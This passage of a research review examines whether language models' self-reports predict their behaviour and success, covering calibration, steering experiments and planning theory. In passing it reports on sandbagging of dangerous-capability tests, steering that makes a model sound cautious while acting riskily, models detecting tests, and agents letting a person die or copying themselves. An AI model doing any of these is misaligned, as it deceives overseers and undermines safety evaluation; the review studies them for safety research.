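The three frontier models were not clearly better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17). This interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement, and none of the three is now among the strongest models. Reasoning improved forecasts for two of the three when they had the exact items, but it also improved their general forecasts.

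The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, may have used the models' histories better than the models did because it is better at reading such records. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read the histories of all six. Models scored 0.24 when forecasting from their own history and 0.25 when forecasting from another model's. The useful information was in the record, and models had no advantage in interpreting records of their own behaviour.

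Training a model on its record has a different problem, which is that it can change the behaviour the model is learning to predict. Four models learned to predict how much more often they would endorse a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. Training moved this gap by 0.27 on average in Llama-3.3-70B but by only 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B. After training, Llama's forecasts scored 0.74 against its behaviour before training and 0.93 against its behaviour afterwards, while Gemma's scored 0.94 and 0.95.

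Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On the discrimination evaluation, the correlation for Llama's self-reports rose by 0.22. The cross-model average, which uses no information from Llama, also improved by 0.13, because Llama's behaviour had become more typical. The remaining gain of 0.09 may be specific to Llama. All four models had a gain of this kind on this evaluation, but not consistently on pushback or exam accuracy.

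The evidence is weakest where there is the most for a model to know about its own behaviour. In the airline evaluations, each correlation is based on only seven conditions, and the "exact items" show only the opening of a conversation that may run for dozens of steps. Several frontier models never misbehaved in some evaluations, so there were no differences to predict, and these models may have recognised that they were being tested. Of the 13 claims that Blandfort and Pawar fixed in advance, nine held, one held partly and three failed. The data could not establish one of the failed claims, that frontier models' self-reports are at most trivially better.

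### Telling one model from another

Another way to control for general knowledge is to compare models with each other, because beliefs about AI assistants that all models share can't predict which of them is more cautious. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, made this comparison with a questionnaire about behaviours typical of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Most earlier studies had used human personality tests, which might cover the wrong traits for models.

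Each of the 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. A panel of three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample. The panel's ratings agreed fairly well with the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09.

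Noisy ratings don't explain this, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. People rated guardedness most consistently, yet self-reported guardedness correlated at −0.14 with their ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models that estimate is very uncertain, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

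Models described themselves differently from one another, and each repeated its own description very consistently. A self-description can therefore be stable and distinctive without matching the model's behaviour.

Using language models as judges can hide the problem. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model panel's ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04) and comes from a single uncorrected test, but it is a reason to check self-reports against human ratings too.

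*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) also reports large gaps between questionnaire scores and measured behaviour, averaging 22.7 percentage points. The largest gap was in acting rashly on negative emotion, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were, so errors in self-reports are not always flattering. Behaviour also varied by an average of 23.4 points depending on the type of task, such as making a decision, giving advice or carrying out instructions, so a single self-description can't match behaviour across all of them.

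### When statements do predict acts

Self-reports seem to match behaviour better when the questions are specific and the model acts in the same conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of questionnaire on 11 models. One measured the Big Five, broad personality traits such as agreeableness, which predict particular acts only weakly even in people. The other was based on the theory of planned behaviour, from psychology, and had questions about a particular act in a particular context. A question might be whether the model intends to turn cards over carefully in the card game it is about to play.

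For each model, the researchers varied the sampling settings and system prompt and checked whether its stated intentions and behaviour changed together. On risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, similar to typical results for people. The most predictive Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

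A fixed idea of how assistants behave can't explain the 0.40, because it would give the same forecast under every setting. More likely, the questionnaire influenced the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy when asked to evaluate it. When they put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relationship between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias. Within a single conversation, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped answers. The researchers count this as coherence because psychologists see the same pattern in people, but the stated intention would still mislead anyone who used it as a forecast.

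Giving models a persona made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports. Each new user starts a separate conversation with an assistant, so the results from separate conversations are the relevant ones. They offer little support for asking an assistant in advance how it will respond to pushback.

Models' stated preferences also sometimes predict their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models which entities they preferred, then observed their behaviour without telling them to act on those preferences. All five gave donation advice in line with their preferences and refused more often when asked to recommend donations to entities they liked less. On a question-answering benchmark, two models were slightly more accurate for preferred entities, one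 was less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. The study found no sign that preferences affected performance on complex agentic tasks.

Asking a model for donation advice is close to asking the original question, because recommending an entity is nearly the same as stating a preference for it. Doing better work for that entity is a different kind of act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would do better work in return for outcomes they had ranked highly. They conclude that a model's consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate it in other settings.

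*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Models worked on an agentic task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. This doesn't directly contradict the result from Slama and colleagues, because persistence may be more sensitive to preferences than quality is.

The way researchers elicit a preference also matters. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models and argue that forcing a choice between two options mixes real preferences with effects of the question format. Planning can also complicate comparisons between stated preferences and choices, because a player may give up something now to gain more later. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by predicting choices only in the last round of games. Predictions based on the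 models' stated preferences still differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money they obtained for themselves.

### Moving the report without moving the act

Questionnaires and tasks use different prompts, so a gap between a model's answers and its behaviour might come from the wording. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for a cause inside the network. They steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by adding the same direction to the activations during both questionnaires and gambling games. If one internal risk preference controlled both the answers and the bets, adding the direction should change both.

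The effect depended on how the researchers built the direction. Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and game behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had only weak, inconsistent effects on self-reports. Directions built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" changed both. But when the researchers removed components linked to simple cues, such as a preference for larger numbers, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

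The directions that moved reports and those that moved behaviour were nearly at right angles. Removing any overlap with the other group left 92 to 102% of their effects. The researchers then combined a behaviour direction $B$ with a report direction $S$:

$$v=\text{normalise}\big[(1-\beta)B\pm\beta S\big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the report direction. With the plus sign, reported and actual risk-taking usually moved together. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model sound more cautious while it took more risks.

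This seems to conflict with the finding by Wang, Engels and colleagues that one vector trained on risky choices changed both a model's choices and its self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model. The tasks may also matter. A direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it may represent how to play that game more than a general taste for risk. That could explain why it hardly affected a questionnaire about risk. The experiment shows that reports and behaviour can have separate causes in small models, but they could still share a cause in larger models or for other traits.

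A model can also act against its own correct report about its surroundings. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a small maze to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The paper describes three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose that direction.

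They also measured the gap on a larger scale. They estimated the model's belief $q$ about the state of the maze from its activations, and the value $g$ it placed on each state from its choices. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $T(s,a)$, the belief–action gap for the chosen action $a_t$ is

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a_t))\big].$$

If the best move has an expected value of 1.2 and the model makes one worth 0.7, the gap is 0.5. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The model's estimated beliefs about the maze became less precise as it reasoned, so the improvement did not come from a better understanding of the maze.

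The size of the improvement is uncertain. When the model chose among four actions, the estimated values predicted only 29% of its choices before reasoning and 45% after. Okcu and colleagues inferred these values from the model's own actions, so a better fit after reasoning could itself make the gap look smaller.

### From questionnaires to agents

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence about an agent, which is a model inside a scaffold (software that feeds it information, carries out its commands and often gives it a memory). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

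1. People use these questionnaires to judge how an AI system will behave in the real world.
2. This works only if a model's answers carry over to the agents built on it, and if its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another.
3. Answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent differ in the inputs, the possible outputs, the interaction with an environment and the internal processing.
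4. Such differences often change what a model does.
5. The answers are therefore not good evidence about agents unless someone shows that they predict agents' behaviour.

An example illustrates the third premise. In a questionnaire, a researcher might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, point out that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A real agent might instead find the news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out the opportunity or offer a yes-or-no choice, and copying itself would take many small steps.

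Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support the fourth premise by citing work in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. The maze experiments also support the premise. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-favourite move was correct, the model usually switched its preference to that move, including in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. An agent's action can therefore depend on reasoning that doesn't exist yet when someone asks what it would do.

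The best reply accepts the first four premises but denies that they make the answers poor evidence. A test doesn't have to resemble what it predicts. For example, answers to a personality questionnaire can indicate who will enjoy a party. Even if agents behave worse than their answers suggest, the answers could still rank models or situations correctly. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young largely agree. They accept that good questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat, and they propose testing questionnaires for broader risks on models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave dangerously, which a valid questionnaire should identify.

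The evidence gives this reply only modest support. On the four agentic evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves*, direct self-reports correlated with behaviour at between 0.00 and 0.19. When models were asked which of two situations was more likely to lead to the act, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.27. This suggests that comparisons are a more promising format than percentages, but the correlations are still far too low for a developer to rely on the answers for safety.

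Tests of agents must also meet the second premise, and a realistic format does not guarantee this. Blandfort and Pawar generated stand-in scenarios from the original test prompts. These kept the email inbox format but rarely recreated what had led to the harmful choice. Models that had let a person die in up to 85% of the original runs behaved well in nearly all of the stand-ins.

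## Predicting what one knows and whether one will succeed

To forecast whether it will succeed at a task, an agent has to predict both what it will do and whether that will work. In the notation of the self-prediction problem, the property $g(y)$ is 1 if the reply $y$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An assistant could know which option it will choose in an exam and still misjudge its chances, because whether that option is right depends on facts about law or chemistry, not about the assistant. Success is easy to measure, however. Exam questions have answer keys and programming tasks have automatic tests, so researchers can score thousands of forecasts with little effort.

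### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if things happen as often as it predicts. Of all the tasks to which a calibrated agent gives a 70% chance of success, it completes 70%. If $\hat p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, calibration means

$$P(y=1\mid\hat p=q)=q\quad\text{for every forecast } q \text{ the agent makes.}$$

Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to successes than to failures. The usual measure is again AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots, for each cut-off, the share of successes with forecasts above it against the share of failures with forecasts above it.

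Suppose an agent forecasts its chances of success on four tasks as 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and succeeds at the first and third. The success has the higher forecast in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair in which the success was forecast at 70% and the failure at 80%.

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome,

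$$B=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2,$$

so 0 is perfect and lower is better. The four forecasts score $(0.01+0.64+0.09+0.36)/4=0.275$. An agent that said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better, although it would not rank the tasks at all. The first agent loses because it is overconfident, with an average forecast of 75% and a success rate of 50%.

Now suppose it succeeds at the first two tasks and fails at the last two. Every success has a higher forecast than every failure, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the average forecast is still 25 points too high. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so subtracting 25 points from each would leave it at 1 but lower the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.1625. Conversely, an agent that always forecasts its own average success rate is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

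### A task that pays 10 and costs 30

Calibration matters most when failure is expensive. Suppose someone offers an agent a task that pays 10 if it succeeds and costs 30 if it fails. With a probability $p$ of success, accepting is worth on average

$$10p-30(1-p)=40p-30,$$

and declining is worth nothing. The agent should therefore accept only if $p$ is above 75%. An agent that believes it has an 80% chance expects to gain 2, so it accepts. If it really succeeds 60% of the time, it loses 6 on average. Its reasoning from the forecast to the decision is sound, and the whole loss comes from the forecast.

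Such an agent may still be able to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy for it, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% rate, which gives the same average of 60%. It forecasts 84% for the easy ones and 76% for the hard ones, accepts them all and loses 6 per task on average. But its forecasts separate successes from failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81. A developer with a record of the results could replace 84% with 90% and 76% with 30%. The agent would then accept only the easy tasks and gain an average of 6 on each, or 3 per task offered. An agent that couldn't tell easy from hard could at best learn to forecast 60% every time, decline everything and earn nothing. A record of outcomes is enough to correct overconfidence, but rescaling the forecasts can't make an agent better at telling which tasks it will succeed at.

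### Forecasts when failure costs money

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues studied two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives to answering a question correctly, without reference to a particular answer. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models can have useful signals of this kind when the question is in the right format, and their work helped to make calibration the standard way to study what models know about their own knowledge.

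Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before making a prediction. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this. The Claude models, however, improved at it and became less overconfident as their general ability increased.

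In a second experiment, each model could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, seeing the results of earlier ones as it went. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Half the tasks were solvable, so a model that accepted or declined everything would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. They could already rank the tasks to some extent, but had been accepting ones they were too unlikely to solve. Even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast of its chance of success stayed above 50%.

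Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given these inflated forecasts. For each level of profit $w$, they found the forecast $p_T(w)$ that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and the models kept to this threshold quite consistently. A rational agent at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility $u$ satisfies

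$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\big(1-p_T(w)\big)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

With equal stakes, an agent that cares only about average profit has a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 70% would mean that losing a dollar matters $0.7/0.3\approx2.3$ times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

This is weaker evidence of rationality than it looks. The equation guarantees that the calculated utility rises with profit for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 100%, though Barkan and colleagues count this in the models' favour. The steady thresholds are the remaining evidence, but the models wrote their forecast and decision in the same line, so the forecast may have shaped the decision. The apparent risk aversion could also reflect a gap between stated confidence and behaviour, since a model that writes 70% but acts as if its chance were 50% makes the same choices as a loss-averse model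 that acts on its stated 70%. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from whatever guides a model's decisions.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids this problem by testing whether models can use their confidence strategically instead of relying on their self-reports. Frontier models released since early 2024 showed increasing evidence that they can assess and use their confidence that they will answer factual and reasoning questions correctly.

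Models also needed little knowledge about themselves in particular to make good decisions about the contracts. Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from those that all the models had solved or all had failed, with a small adjustment for two models released later. A model could therefore choose well just by judging how hard a task is for language models in general.

Developers worry that a model might deliberately score below its true ability on a test of dangerous skills, but overconfidence could make this easier to detect. To hit a particular score, a model must accurately predict which questions it can solve. An overconfident model will fail some of the questions it tries to get right, so it will score lower than intended. Barkan and colleagues think this shortfall would be large enough to detect in the models they tested, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

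### Before, during and after a long task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents forecast their own success better as they work through a long task and learn more about it. They asked ten models for a new forecast after every step on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that can take dozens of steps. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

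*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code across four files. A separate agent built on the same model made each forecast. Before the work began, this agent could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw a record of the first 25, 50 or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished solution, either in the ordinary way or with instructions to look for bugs.

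| Average forecast of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Seeing the finished solution did not help the agents tell successes from failures. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these drops could be due to chance, but one would have expected an improvement. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent gave itself a 45% chance of successfully adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, because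 it was unsure of the setting's exact internal name. After reading a tidy-looking solution, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the solution failed.

Forecasts of success fell during the work by similar amounts whether the task was going to succeed or fail, so the decline doesn't show growing realism. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points). The average forecast dropped from 58% to 17%, so it had to pass the true rate of 27% at some point, and coming close to that rate late in the task is no evidence of insight.

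The trend is also the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models. One possible reason is that the agents in Barkan's study judged their own work while doing it, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent read the record and look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks differed as well.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount on failures (12 points) as on successes (11 points), and Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling the ordinary forecasts with a standard formula gave far better calibration. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These two models may have found real faults, since their forecasts fell more on failures, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

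A developer could beat all these forecasts by always predicting each model's average success rate. For a model that succeeds at a rate $p$, a constant forecast of $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from any single forecast in the study were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively. The developer wouldn't know the exact rate before the first task, but a few dozen results would give a usable estimate.

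For 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed beforehand on whether they were more likely to succeed or fail, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. They seem to have based their predictions on how manageable the task looked, with little regard for their own record. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gives an example from tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of solving the same task. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen never solved it. On another task, though, their forecasts differed in the right direction. Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

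All three models in that study were overconfident on average, GLM by 13 points and the two small models by 22 and 38. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its forecasts, but by less than its success rate fell, so each model's overconfidence grew by two or three points.

### What a model learns from its own accuracy

These studies relied on prompting, which might not bring out everything a model could report. Training a model on its own results is a more direct approach. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. They finetuned a copy of each model, with a simple output unit attached, to predict this accuracy before answering. They tested the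 predictions on whole categories held out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

On the held-back categories, the trained forecasts correlated with accuracy at 0.73, compared with only 0.04 for the untrained models' forecasts. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of training, because the untrained models had to write a percentage in response to a bare text prompt, without the chat format that many of them were built for, while the trained copies produced a number directly from their activations. The trained copies could also no longer answer the questions, so each was a forecaster made from the model rather than the working model itself.

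Yax and colleagues wanted to know what the copies had learned. They compared the forecasts with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answer is on one option. If a model gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ to $M$ options, its consistency is

$$C=1-\frac{H}{\log M},\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j.$$

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

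On medical questions, the forecasts for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models generally showed the same pattern.

Distance from the training questions seems to explain the difference. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, which is close to the multiplication by longer numbers in the training set. Ophthalmology is much further from the other medical subjects. Forecasts from models trained on arithmetic also tracked accuracy only on arithmetic, and tracked consistency on questions about science or medicine. Over 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the closer the forecast was to consistency.

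The training method makes this understandable. It penalises squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average accuracy $A$ given the available information $I$,

$$\hat p=\mathbb{E}[A\mid I].$$

For questions close to the training data, this information includes the model's results on similar questions. If the model has often failed at a certain kind of multiplication, the copy can learn to predict a low chance of success on that kind, just as an outside examiner could. For an unfamiliar subject there are no such results, so the copy can use only how concentrated the model's own answer distribution is, which the network can compute for any question.

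The concentration of a model's answers doesn't distinguish confident errors from confident knowledge. Training text contains mistakes, and a model can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. If 80% of a model's highly concentrated answers are right, the best forecast from concentration alone is about 80% for each of them, including the wrong ones. Such forecasts are well calibrated but can't identify the errors. In the medical test, Qwen's forecasts were high for questions it reliably got right and also for many it reliably got wrong. They never fell below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although its accuracy often did.

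Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge and accuracy tracking to what an observer learns from watching. Consistency tracking is a plausible case of reading an internal state. It appeared early in training and persisted when the researchers attached the output unit halfway through the network, so it doesn't depend on copying the final answer probabilities. Accuracy tracking largely disappeared with the unit in that position. But consistency describes only what the model would answer, and in an unfamiliar subject the model has no way to check that answer against the truth.

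Training an agent to predict its results on longer tasks may have a similar limit. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for stating confidence that matched its results, mainly on simulated household tasks. It learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, and it completed as many tasks as before. However, it did not learn to recognise which attempts at the same task would fail. Its stated confidence is therefore useful for deciding whether to accept a task, but much less useful for deciding whether to abandon an attempt that is going badly.

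A model that is good at judging whether its answers to individual questions are right may still misjudge which abilities are its strongest. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's did, and it was better calibrated. But it was worse at ranking seven broad abilities by the model's actual performance.

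### Underestimating general ability

Recent models tend to make the opposite error when asked about their overall ability instead of a particular task. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, a post describing quick experiments, Variengien (2026) had models estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models placed themselves too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest line, gave themselves similar scores.

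The models also couldn't name their size or version without a system prompt, though they could name their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Variengien then let them search the web and write code to test their own abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date. This inference doesn't use their test results, and an outsider would identify them the same way.

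Variengien suggests that models base their view of themselves more on text about earlier models than on their own behaviour. If so, a model's estimate of its abilities is a learned description, and an outdated one, because most of the text was written before the model existed. As long as each generation is more capable than the last, it will underestimate what the model can do.

A model can underestimate its general ability and still be overconfident about single tasks, because the two forecasts can draw on different information. Its general estimate may start from what it has read about AI systems, while its forecast for a single task starts from a description that often makes the task look simpler than it is. For example, a short bug report doesn't list all the ways a fix could fail.

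The choice of tasks also affects whether an agent appears overconfident. An agent that forecasts a 70% chance of success on any task that looks well specified will be 35 points too high on a benchmark where it succeeds 35% of the time, and 25 points too low on one where it succeeds 95% of the time. Researchers favour hard benchmarks because easy ones don't separate good models from better ones, so their results will lean towards overconfidence. Psychologists have long reported that people also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suvarna and colleagues' finding that forecasts fell less than success rates on harder tasks fits this explanation. Asking the same models for both kinds of forecast, over tasks from very easy to very hard, would be a better test.

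Both errors suggest that models give too little weight to their own results. Searching a record of past attempts could help, but an agent can discover overconfidence more easily than underconfidence. In the task that earns 10 for success and loses 30 for failure, an agent that believes it will succeed 80% of the time but succeeds only 60% of the time takes the task and could learn from its failures. An agent that believes 70% but would succeed 90% of the time declines the task, which is worth 6 on average, and so gets no results that could correct its forecast.

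## Planning with a model of one's own future behaviour

An agent may decline a task because it doubts its ability, but it may also decline a task it could complete because it expects to give up halfway. Any plan with more than one step includes an assumption about what the agent will do later. Suppose that finishing a project is worth 10, abandoning it costs 5, and not starting is worth 0. The agent is able to finish, but it predicts from its record that there is a 90% chance it will abandon the project. If it plans as though it will finish, starting is worth 10. If it uses its prediction, starting is worth

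$$0.1\times10+0.9\times(-5)=-3.5,$$

so it should decline. With a chance $p$ of finishing, starting is worth $15p-5$, so the project is worth starting only if $p$ is above one third.

Economists call a planner that ignores such a forecast naive and one that uses it sophisticated. A sophisticated planner can also see the value of changing the forecast. If a promise to a colleague would cut the chance of abandoning to 20%, starting would be worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times5=7$, and the agent should accept any loss below 7 to make the promise. A naive planner expects to finish anyway, so it sees no reason to make the promise.

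### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to plan this way. In a 1986 paper, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He could do so, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declines, someone else will write a decent review.

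Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, who hold that whether Professor Procrastinate ought to agree to review a book depends on what he would actually do afterwards. He would not write the review, so he ought to decline. Possibilists hold that it depends on the best he could do, so he ought to accept, since only his own later choices would stop him from writing. But if he accepts and doesn't write, he brings about the worst outcome. Actualism also has an awkward result, which Jackson and Pargetter accept. He ought to accept and write, since that is the best course open to him, yet he ought not to accept.

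The main objection to actualism is that it lets people use their own faults as excuses. Suppose a manager is about to send a colleague an insulting email. If he doesn't send it, he will walk over and shout at her, which is worse, though he could easily do neither. Actualism seems to imply that he ought to send the email, only because of his bad temper. An actualist can reply that he also ought to do neither, and that he is to blame if he does either. Even so, he could truthfully tell his colleague that he ought to have insulted her, given what he would otherwise have done.

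Some philosophers hold a middle position called securitism, which counts a course of action as an option only if the agent's present intentions would ensure that it happens. If resolving now to stay calm would keep the manager from shouting, he has a third option and ought to take it; otherwise that option isn't open to him. What an agent ought to do then depends partly on how well its intentions control its later behaviour, which is a factual matter. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen instead distinguish two senses of "ought", a possibilist one for moral obligation and an actualist one for practical advice.

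Artificial planners should probably separate predicting a behaviour from accepting it. An assistant that expects to give in to a persistent user should use that forecast when it decides whether to hand the case to a human. Its developers can still treat giving in as a fault and try to fix it.

### AIXI and its best later self

The theory of ideal agents involves a similar choice between assuming that an agent will later act as well as possible and predicting how it will actually act. The standard model in this theory is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power, and no real computer can run it exactly.

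At each step, AIXI takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r$. The history $h$ is everything that has happened so far. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers a very large class of them, typically every environment that a computer program could produce. It gives each environment $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu\mid h)$, which starts higher for simpler environments and changes by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. Its prediction of the next percept is the weighted average

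$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a).$$

AIXI then chooses the action with the highest value $Q^*$, where

$$Q^*(h,a)=\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(hae,a')\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward. The maximum over $a'$ means that AIXI assumes it will choose the best action at every later step.

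In the project example, AIXI would therefore value starting at 10. This isn't naive, because AIXI will repeat the same calculation after it starts and will then finish. A possibilist and an actualist would give it the same advice. The disadvantage is that AIXI has to search every possible sequence of future actions and percepts again after each new percept.

### Replacing the search with a forecast

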